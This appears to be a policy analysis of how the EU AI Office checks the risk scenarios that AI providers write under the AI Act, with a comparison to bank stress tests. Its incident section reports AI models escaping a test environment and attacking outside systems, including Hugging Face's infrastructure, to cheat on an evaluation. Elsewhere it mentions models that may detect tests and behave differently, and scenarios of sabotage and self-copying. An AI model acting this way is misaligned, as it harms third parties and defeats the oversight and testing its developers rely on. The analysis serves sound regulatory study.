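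Civil society has a weaker position. The AI Act's Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests, and Uuk reports that in November it elected a co-chair from each side, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata. Measure 2.1 does not name the Forum among the bodies whose information signatories must consider, so signatories may not have to consider its views unless the AI Office endorses them or raises them itself.

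The AI Office's staff also help to develop the methods that companies use. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced an article that the Office wrote with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The article is about how evaluations can give meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden. Companies would be unwise to ignore it when deciding how much testing a scenario deserves, although a journal article is not official guidance.

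The Office can do only some of this work itself. Shortly before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. The two counts may not cover exactly the same posts, but the gap is wide enough to explain why the Office pays for outside expertise.

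### The €9 million tender

In spring 2025 the Commission opened a public tender for technical help with systemic risks, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts its value at €9,080,000, split into six lots. Four lots correspond to the specified systemic risks, a fifth covers sociotechnical risks, and the sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models, especially models that act as agents. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5m, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years, which is little for a subject as broad as loss of control.

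The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the official notice, sets similar tasks for the five risk lots:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds
- develop new evaluation tools that remain private to the Commission
- fit existing public evaluations into the same risk framework
- write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessment
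- carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as adversarial testing and studies of uplift
- brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents, sources of risk and mitigations

The workshops will give the AI Office its own scenarios to compare with a provider's. The notice does not mention providers as participants, so the Office's scenario for a biological attack could be quite different from the one in a company's Model Report. The Office could share its scenarios with signatories, who would then have to take them into account under Measure 2.1, or keep them private and use them only to judge what signatories submit. It has good reason to keep the evaluation tools secret, because developers could train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. It has less reason to keep the outline of a scenario secret, because providers can't use an outline they don't know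 about.

The reporting template might matter more than the scenarios. If the AI Office asked signatories to use it, they would have to consider anything it had a box for, such as the attacker's skill or the expected number of victims, even though Measure 2.2 requires neither.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the team for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the other members as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for engineering the evaluations. Over three years, the team is to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, then build and run evaluations based on them. In the announcement, FAR.AI does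 not commit to publishing the scenarios.

FAR.AI also has a subcontract for adversarial testing in the lot on harmful manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark as collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 and includes a risk modelling method and a "technical compliance toolkit". The announcements from FAR.AI and Technopolis do not name the teams for cyber offence, loss of control or the shared software.

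On 19 October 2026, GovAI, one of the subcontractors, published recommendations on the subject of its lot in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. GovAI describes the paper as the work of experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, and does not mention the contract in its summary. *Managing Biological Risks* finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks, and that their methods and baselines differ too much for easy comparison.

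GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. It also wants providers to evaluate trusted access programmes, which give selected users capabilities that others do not get. This affects scenarios because a provider that considers only attacks by anonymous members of the public will miss the person who passes the vetting and then misuses the extra access. GovAI acknowledges that some of its proposals would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

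### Outside evaluators and domain experts

A provider is unlikely to know much about growing pathogens or running a power grid, so it needs people who do. Measure 3.1 lists expert interviews and panels among the methods a signatory can use to gather information about a risk. It also lists surveys, community consultations and other research with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. These are all examples, so a signatory could rely on web searches and a literature review if it judged them appropriate. Experts usually answer only the questions the company asks them. If a company asks a virologist only how hard one laboratory technique is, the virologist may never learn that the scenario assumes the attacker works alone.

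Independent evaluators have a stronger position once a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If evaluators discover a use that the signatory had not imagined, the signatory must consider it in its continuing assessment.

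The signatory still chooses the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria. A preference for experienced model testers could exclude, for instance, a hospital security team that knows how ransomware spreads through a ward but has never tested an AI model. The AI Office has examined what evaluators need to be competent and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on this. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asks experts for input on embedded evaluations. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could see far more of how it chose its scenarios than someone who tests the finished model.

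### A small circle of experts

Some of the same people and organisations have several roles in this process. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the Safety and Security chapter. One of them, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI when the Commission appointed him. GovAI now models threats for the AI Office and publishes advice on complying with the Code. Another, Marta Ziosi, led the 2026 review of open problems in frontier AI risk management. SaferAI researchers helped write the papers by Touzet, Murray and their colleagues on how to build and quantify scenarios, and SaferAI now belongs to the consortium that will build scenarios for the AI Office.

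Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code before winning the contract on sociotechnical risks, and it presents the new project as building on that work. SecureBio (2026) describes its role as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU and the US government will therefore both rely partly on SecureBio's idea of what a biological attack looks like.

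These overlaps, though not evidence of misconduct, may mean that checks which look independent share the same assumptions. For example, if everyone in the field pictured a biological attacker as a novice who needs step-by-step help, a scenario about a novice would satisfy the provider's own experts, the outside evaluators and the AI Office's contractors. None of them would test whether the model helps a trained team work faster. People who know each other well may also hesitate to call a colleague's method inadequate.

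The usual reply is that very few people can do this work. The Code's drafters described the market for first-rate technical experts willing to work in government as extremely tight, and urged the Commission to recruit more aggressively and pay more. Murray and colleagues had similar difficulty recruiting specialists for their cyber study. If the AI Office excluded everyone who had worked on the Code or published on risk modelling, it would lose most of the people who understand the scenarios it has to judge.

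The reply is persuasive about hiring these experts, but less so about relying on them alone. Epidemiologists, hospital managers and police officers can criticise a scenario without being able to build a Bayesian network. They know a great deal about how attacks unfold and have no stake in any particular method of modelling AI risk. The sociotechnical team, which combines a research institute, an auditing group and university academics, seems less exposed to the problem than the weapons-risk team, where secrecy also limits how many people can take part.

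### Should providers write their own scenarios?

Providers know the most about their models, which is the best argument for letting them write the scenarios. They can run a version without safeguards, inspect the training data and see how customers use the product. Anthropic's account of sabotage, for example, depends on how much of the company's code its models write and how closely staff review it. An outsider could have guessed at the pathways but would have struggled to tell which conditions already existed inside the company.

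Providers can also work faster. Nine months passed between the opening of the Commission's tender and FAR.AI's announcement that it had won one of the lots, and the team then had three years of work ahead. A company that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long for somebody else's scenario. It also wouldn't want to share details of an unreleased product, or of a working way around its filters, with more people than necessary. Confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives, but each additional reader could still leak it.

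A company that writes a demanding scenario has to run more expensive tests, and may expose a gap in its own safeguards or delay its launch. This can affect which scenarios it tests even if nobody acts dishonestly. A team with several plausible scenarios and limited time will naturally start with those it knows how to test, and may not get to the others.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects more broadly that providers still partly set the definitions that the AI Office enforces. They also judge what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Because they need not disclose these judgements as decisions, a regulator may mistake them for technical findings. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For a scenario, this might mean recording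 which attackers the provider considered and why it dropped some of them. The provider could still write its own scenarios, but it would find it harder to leave out an awkward case unnoticed.

The evidence from AI companies so far supports both sides. Anthropic's sabotage scenario is far more detailed than any of the samples in METR's template, which suggests that inside knowledge improves scenarios. Anthropic also chose novice attackers for its Claude Opus 4 scenario, which led to stronger protections. A company that always picked the most convenient scenario would have avoided that choice.

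The clearest example of a blind spot comes from the same company, whose biological filters missed contractor traffic. In August, it decided to leave honest mistakes out of the sabotage scenario. That may have been a sensible way to make the argument more precise, but it removed a pathway that could embarrass the company, since its models write much of its software.

The lack of detail on manipulation is harder to interpret. METR's template has the same gap, although METR has no model to sell. This suggests that the gap is mainly due to the difficulty of the subject, rather than to OpenAI avoiding a sensitive one, and that outside authors would not automatically do better.

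None of these cases compares a provider's scenarios with an outsider's for the same model, which would be the most direct test of who writes better ones. The FAR.AI team's work could allow such a test if the AI Office compares the finished scenarios with those in the Model Reports and publishes at least the main differences. Researchers have studied the effects of self-interest much more closely in banks that model their own losses than in AI providers.

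## How can the AI Office check the scenarios?

The AI Office receives each signatory's Framework and Model Reports in full, while the public sees much less. Since August 2026, the Commission can also act through the Office to demand further documents, test models and prepare fines. Checking a scenario is still harder than checking whether a company has filed its paperwork, because the reviewer has to judge an imagined event against a standard that requires only what is "appropriate".

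### What the Office receives

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to send the Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it. The signatory must also provide the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact the report only where national security laws require this. That exception could matter for nuclear scenarios, since some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

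A signatory that needs more time can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the full documentation of the risk analysis, so the scenarios may reach the Office three weeks after the public gets the model.

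The Office can also ask for records. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods, although they need not store all this in one place. These records could be more useful than the Model Report for checking scenarios. The report might describe only the ransom attack on hospitals, while the records show that the company also considered an attack on water utilities and dropped it.

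### What the Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity: to request information, to evaluate a model and to require measures. The Commission can back these powers with fines, and the Scientific Panel can prompt it to act.

| Power | Main condition | Possible use for scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the Scientific Panel (Article 90) | The Panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level | Warn of an attack that providers have overlooked |
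| Request for information (Article 91) | The Office needs the information to assess compliance | Ask why a company chose one attacker and dropped another |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Test whether the model can complete the steps |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Depends on the measure | Require stronger mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
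| Fine (Article 101) | The provider acted intentionally or negligently | Penalise an inadequate risk assessment |

A simple majority of the Panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, among them Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter. They know better than most what the drafters meant by an appropriate scenario, but they may be slow to notice gaps in the chapter.

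The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to request a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, which helps keep the test questions secret.

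Outside experts can carry out these evaluations for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contract they had with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. Many experienced evaluators work for the developers, so this could rule out some of the people best able to test a difficult scenario.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9bn. Article 101 also applies the 3% ceiling to companies that ignore requests for information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5m for them.

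Article 93 is of limited help in improving scenarios. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and authorised representatives, but it does not mention Article 55 in the same way. The Commission can require new mitigations only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If a company had left out a scenario, the Office would more likely ask for the missing analysis under Article 91 and keep the option of a fine. The company could also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make them binding.

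### Does the Office approve models before release?

Companies do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. If the Office reads a Model Report and raises no objection, it has not certified the scenarios and can still challenge them later.

The Commission can still act before a model is released. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models that are not yet on the market. Under the implementing act, it can also order interim measures in urgent cases, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding of an infringement.

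The AI Office may not learn about a danger in time. A provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the condition for systemic risk, but the notification doesn't have to include scenarios. Unless the provider volunteers more or an employee speaks up, the Office may first read about the hospital attack scenario on the day the model comes out.

### What can it contest?

Failing to follow the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. To fine a company over its scenarios, the Commission would have to show that the company had intentionally or negligently failed to assess its risks as Article 55 requires. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

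This makes it hard for the Commission to punish a company for a debatable judgement. Two competent analysts' estimates of how many criminals would attempt the hospital attack might differ by a factor of ten, and the Commission could not easily show that the lower estimate was negligent. It would also struggle to require a seventh scenario from a company that had written six.

The Office is on firmer ground when a company's own documents conflict with each other or with an explicit duty. It could object if:

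- the company had written no scenario for one of the four specified systemic risks
- a scenario was too vague for anyone to model a pathway from it
- testers had used weaker methods than the attackers in the scenario would
- the company had ignored relevant information from the Office
- the company could not explain an important choice

Many disputes will probably fall in between. Suppose a company has written three plausible cyber scenarios but none about the power grid. If it can show that its model gives negligible help with the software that controls power stations, it has a good reason for the omission. If nobody at the company considered the power grid, the omission is much harder to defend.

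### Reviewing a scenario on paper

The AI Office's contractors are to write a reference procedure for risk assessment. Until it is ready, a reviewer could start by checking the scenarios' coverage, which requires only documents. For the hospital scenario, the reviewer would compare the company's list of scenarios with known incidents, reports of misuse and the ways people can reach the model. Someone might use it through the public website, through a business customer's product, as a contractor, or by stealing a copy. The company needn't write a scenario for each of these, but the reviewer should ask about any it has ignored.

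The reviewer can also check severity on paper, with some outside help and without knowing how the model works. If the scenario involves 300 hospitals that share a software supplier, and the supplier serves 900, the company should explain why the attack would stop at a third of them. A hospital manager could say whether staff would be able to work without the software for a day or a week.

The choice of actor is harder to check, because a company can understate the risk by picking either a weak attacker or a very strong one. An amateur may fail even with the model's help, and a state intelligence service may succeed without it, which makes the model's contribution look small. A moderately skilled criminal group could gain the most. The reviewer can compare the company's choice with police reports and data on how people use the company's models, and can ask what the result would be with a different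 actor.

### Checking the tests and safeguards

A reviewer can spot an obvious mismatch between a scenario and the tests by reading the documents. If the attackers in the scenario have three months and the testers had two days, the reviewer can ask why. It is much harder to tell from a report whether the testers got the model to show everything it could do.

A Model Report must include five random samples for each relevant evaluation, but these help the AI Office only a little. Suppose a technical fault spoiled one test run in ten, and the company counted those runs as failures by the model. The chance that none of the five samples shows the fault is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The Office can request a larger set, and probably should for an important test.

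To be confident about the result, the Office or an independent evaluator would have to run the model. They could give it better tools, more time or further training, then see whether it could complete a step that the company thought it could not. Even this might not be conclusive for a loss-of-control scenario, because a model could detect the test and behave differently.

Evaluators also need to test directly whether a company's mitigations work as well as it assumes. If 300 independent attempts to get around a filter all fail, evaluators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. To be as confident that fewer than one in 10,000 would succeed, they would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. These figures apply only to the kinds of attack they tried, and a new kind could still work every time.

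Claims about several layers of protection deserve particular scrutiny. A company might have two filters that each stop 90% of attacks and conclude that only 1% get through both. That is correct if the filters fail independently, but if the same disguised requests fool both, 10% get through. The reviewer can spot the assumption of independence in the documents but needs access to the filters to test it.

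### Comparing providers

The AI Office receives every signatory's reports, so it is unusually well placed to compare companies. If four providers consider an attacker with insider access and a fifth does not, the Office can ask the fifth why. It cannot share the other providers' scenarios because they are confidential, but it could publish general information about this type of attacker, and signatories would then have to take that information into account.

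For biological risks, however, this is difficult because methods, baselines and reporting formats are inconsistent, as GovAI found. The choice of baseline alone can change how large a model's effect appears. Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 5% of the time with a search engine, 10% with last year's AI model and 20% with the new one. The new model has quadrupled their success rate compared with the search engine, but only doubled it compared with last year's model.

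GovAI also found that the Office has limited information about what companies do when they discover a worrying result, including who hears about it and how quickly the company responds.

Besides a standard format for reporting uplift, its priorities therefore include reports on how well companies' safeguards withstand biological misuse, and company procedures for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents. These proposals would make it easier to follow a scenario from the first warning to the company's response. A common format would not make the scenarios better, and companies might write to fit the form, but the Office could more easily see where companies disagree.

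### The Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. All the requests concerned the duties of general-purpose AI providers, and companies with systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the Office had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests show it now expects companies to be prepared.

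Around this time, the Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel may be particularly useful for checking scenarios, because an employee could report that managers had removed an awkward one before the company finished its Model Report. An outsider would be unlikely to discover the removal.

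Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in a speech five days later that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She did not list scenarios, although they are relevant to all three subjects. The Office came closer to asking about scenarios when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's loss-of-control incidents and what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result.

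According to the European Commission, the Office briefed the Panel on 23 November about these first enforcement actions and where it needs scientific help, and invited members to propose their own topics. The scope of the Panel's work is still undecided, so it will probably be some time before the Office can rely on the Panel for a method of judging scenarios.

Staffing is a more immediate limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on* reports 40 AI safety staff, close to the 36 that Stan reported for the evaluation unit. If ten providers each sent a Model Report every six months covering the four specified risks, the Office would have to review 80 risk assessments a year. A team of that size could read them, but it could hardly test every important claim while also investigating incidents. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation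 that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

The Office could rely more on outside evaluators if it knew which ones to trust. At a workshop in July, it proposed scoring them on their qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations commented on the plan. In October, the European Commission published the Office's current view that an evaluator should know the subject and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A reviewer could use the scores to decide how much weight to give an outside test that a provider cites to support its scenario.

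### Making the companies' choices visible

A scenario and its tests contain many judgements that look like technical details. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so the test didn't show whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's capability rather than underestimate it.

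How a company counts refusals can change a result considerably. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. A company that counts refusals as successes reports 70%, and one that counts them as failures reports 40%. A reviewer who saw only the percentages could conclude that the first company had the more dangerous model.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which companies make judgement calls. Companies would state what they chose at each point and why. The AI Office could then see which choices were common and question companies that repeatedly made unusual ones. For scenarios, the taxonomy might include where to set the threshold for severe harm and when to stop looking for further pathways to harm.

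The next revision of the Code could include the taxonomy, and the Office could compile a first version from public documents. The taxonomy's main weakness is that companies would still describe their own decisions, and someone who chose an easy scenario to save time would probably give a better-sounding reason.

Embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's for an extended period, could check those explanations. For an online workshop in January 2027, the European Commission is asking how long these evaluators should stay and what they should be able to see, such as unreleased models, training data and incident records. It is also asking when a company may delay or redact their findings, and whether the report should then indicate if the missing material affects the conclusions.

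Evaluators with long-term access may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for another contract, so the Office suggests rotating them or requiring a cooling-off period. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories instead. Public officials would not depend on a company for their next contract, but the Office has only 40 staff who work on AI safety, and sending two to each of five laboratories would take a quarter of them.

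### When events test a scenario

A scenario can become outdated without anyone having made a mistake when they wrote it. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives several examples:

- a condition that the company had said would invalidate its justification has occurred
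- the model has gained capabilities, tools or computing power
- people use it in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new evidence suggests that the original tests or risk assessment were materially inaccurate

The update must be based on a full risk assessment, including scenarios. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, the signatory has a "reasonable" amount of time to finish it. The signatory then has five business days to give the finished update to the AI Office.

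Serious incidents also have their own reporting deadlines, which begin when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

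A company must report an incident once it has a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible, as ALLAI explains for critical infrastructure. It must then update the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, after which it has 60 days to send a final report.

Serious incident reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any failure of mitigations, which are also the main parts of a good scenario. A reviewer can compare a report with the scenario to see where the company's expectations were wrong. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may still hesitate to send one, because the Office could use it in an investigation.

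### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that two models were involved, including the flagship, Sol, and that the aim was to cheat on the evaluation. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

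OpenAI had noticed models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI and Anthropic had not published any scenario describing this sequence of events, although some came close. OpenAI's May framework included a model that attacks computer systems on its own, and gave evading monitoring as an example of loss of control. In February, Anthropic had described a model that copies itself out of the company and operates independently. Neither account involves a model breaking out of a test and into another company to get a better score. OpenAI may have had such a scenario in its confidential files, but if so, it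 did not lead staff to stop the evaluation in May.

A scenario that began with a model under test could have shown staff which signs to watch for and when to stop, although it would be unfair to expect a company to predict every detail of an incident. Most cyber scenarios begin with a customer misusing a released model, and a reviewer who looked only for more kinds of customer would have missed this case.

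The escapes in May look like near misses, so the Code may already have required OpenAI to update a Model Report if they involved a model on the market or one similar to it, and if they materially undermined OpenAI's case for accepting the risk. The July intrusion makes the argument for an update much stronger. For an unreleased model, there might have been no Model Report to update, but OpenAI would have to consider the incident in the assessment before release.

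Herbosch (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which disclosed it publicly and told the AI Office. Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, and Hannes Bastians argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one.

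One reason for doubt is that the Act defines a serious incident for finished AI systems, and its list of harms does not explicitly mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's list does, and a signatory that followed it would have had five days to report the intrusion. In the later "RubyGems" case, OpenAI did not submit a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the Commission said the Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. It adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

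OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin's October article, the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Without those first disclosures, the Office might have had little to ask about, and a less forthcoming company might disclose nothing.

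The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exclusion covers both incidents. However, Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An accidental attack on a real company does not clearly count as either excluded testing or testing in real-world conditions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even a model that its developer never releases publicly.

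The answer matters beyond this incident. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the Office could do little about a company whose scenarios left out internal testing, where several of the worst loss-of-control pathways begin.

In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission pursues the risk assessment argument, it will have to decide whether an appropriate set of scenarios would have included a model escaping from its own test.

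## How far does this resemble a supervisory stress test?

Bank supervisors also ask companies to work through hypothetical disasters. In their best-known exercises, supervisors write one scenario for every bank, which avoids arguments about whether a scenario is appropriate. The Code is much more like other supervisory tools, which leave the choice of scenario to the firm.

### How the EU-wide bank test works

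The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that draws up common rules for bank supervision, coordinates a stress test every two years. The most recent, in 2025, covered 64 banks from 17 countries, which hold 75% of the sector's assets according to the EBA. Its main result is a capital ratio:

Capital ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity tier 1 is a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money and past profits it has kept. Risk-weighted assets are a measure of a bank's assets in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Suppose a bank has €16bn of this capital and €100bn of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 16%. In a recession it loses €9bn on loans and investments but earns €6bn from its ordinary business, so its capital falls to €13bn. Its remaining loans also become riskier, which raises risk-weighted assets to €105bn. The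 ratio falls to 12.4%, a drop of about 3.6 percentage points, or 360 basis points.

Public authorities, not the banks, write the scenario. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, designed the adverse scenario with the European Central Bank (ECB), and the ESRB's General Board approved it on 14 January 2025 (ESRB, 2025). The ECB also prepared a matching set of shocks to financial markets, according to *Adverse scenario for the EBA 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Mazzaferro, 2025).

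In the scenario, geopolitical tensions worsen, countries raise trade barriers and energy prices jump. The EU economy shrinks by 6.3% between 2024 and 2027, leaving it 10.4% smaller than in the baseline forecast. The EBA's results report, *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025), describes the scenario as severe but plausible, worse for the EU than the global financial crisis, and not a forecast.

Each bank then projects its losses with its own models, within tight limits. The EBA's methodological note, *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2024), calls this a "constrained bottom-up" approach. The most important limit is the static balance sheet, which means a bank must assume that it replaces every maturing loan with a similar one, keeps the same mix of business and raises no new capital. It therefore cannot reduce its projected losses by planning to sell its worst loans. It must also assume that no borrower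 in default recovers, and that three of its ten largest trading partners fail.

The bank has almost no discretion over some items. Since 2025, a set formula has projected interest income from the bank's starting data. The EBA made this change partly because banks' own projections were often close to the limits anyway.

Supervisors check the data, review the models and compare banks with one another. Banks submit their figures three times, which leaves room for corrections. In 2025, the ECB also briefly visited banks during this review and announced longer inspections of selected banks' stress-testing work, according to the ECB's *Stress test shows that euro area banking sector is resilient* (2025).

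Under the adverse scenario, the 64 banks lost €547bn over three years. Bad loans accounted for €394bn of this and market losses for €98bn. The combined capital ratio fell from 15.8% to 12.1%. Every bank stayed above its binding requirement for common equity tier 1, but one fell below its requirement for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with exposures without weighting them by risk. Seventeen banks would have had to limit payouts such as dividends or bonuses in at least one year. The EBA publishes each bank's results by name.

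Losses in the 2023 test were smaller, at €496bn, but the capital ratio fell further, by 479 basis points. Banks entered the 2025 test with higher profits, which absorbed more of the losses. The ratio therefore measures how well banks withstand a disaster rather than how large the disaster is.

### How the result affects capital requirements

The ECB uses the EU-wide test, which has no pass mark, to set "Pillar 2 guidance", the amount of capital it would like a bank to hold on top of the binding requirements. It first places each bank in a bucket according to the bank's largest fall in capital during the test. Supervisors then choose a figure that reflects the bank's circumstances, within the range for that bucket or, exceptionally, outside it.

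After the 2025 test, average guidance fell from 1.3% to 1.1% of risk-weighted assets, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025). SREP is the supervisors' annual review of each bank. For the invented bank, a change of that size would amount to about €200m of capital. The guidance isn't binding, but supervisors also consider the quality of a bank's submission when they assess its governance and risk management.

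The EBA's draft method for the next exercise, *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), keeps the common scenario and the static balance sheet, and still has no pass mark. Some details change. For example, the test will assume that between two and five of a bank's 40 largest trading partners fail, depending on how risky the bank's portfolio is.

### The Federal Reserve runs its own models

In the United States, the supervisor writes the scenario and does the calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026) explains that the central bank runs the banks' data through models it has developed or selected. A bank can't improve its result by choosing a more favourable model.

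The table compares the latest exercises. The US share price shock comes from The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026), and the other US shocks come from RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

| | EU-wide test, 2025 | US test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 64 | 32 |
| Period | Three years | Nine quarters |
| Unemployment | Up 5.8 percentage points | Up nearly 5.5 points, to 10% |
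| House prices | Down 15.7% | Down about 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 29.5% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% in the first year | Down 58% |
| Total losses | €547bn | Over $708bn |
| Capital ratio | From 15.8% to 12.1% at the end | From 12.8% to a low of 11.2% |

Capital fell by much less in the US test, although property and share prices fell further. This doesn't show that US banks are safer, because the two tests use different models, rules and assumptions. The EU test alone has two headline numbers, a fall of 370 basis points and a fall of 304 under the capital rules that will fully take effect in 2033. Alvarez & Marsal's *2025 EBA Stress Test* (2025) uses 304 to compare Europe with the United States and the UK.

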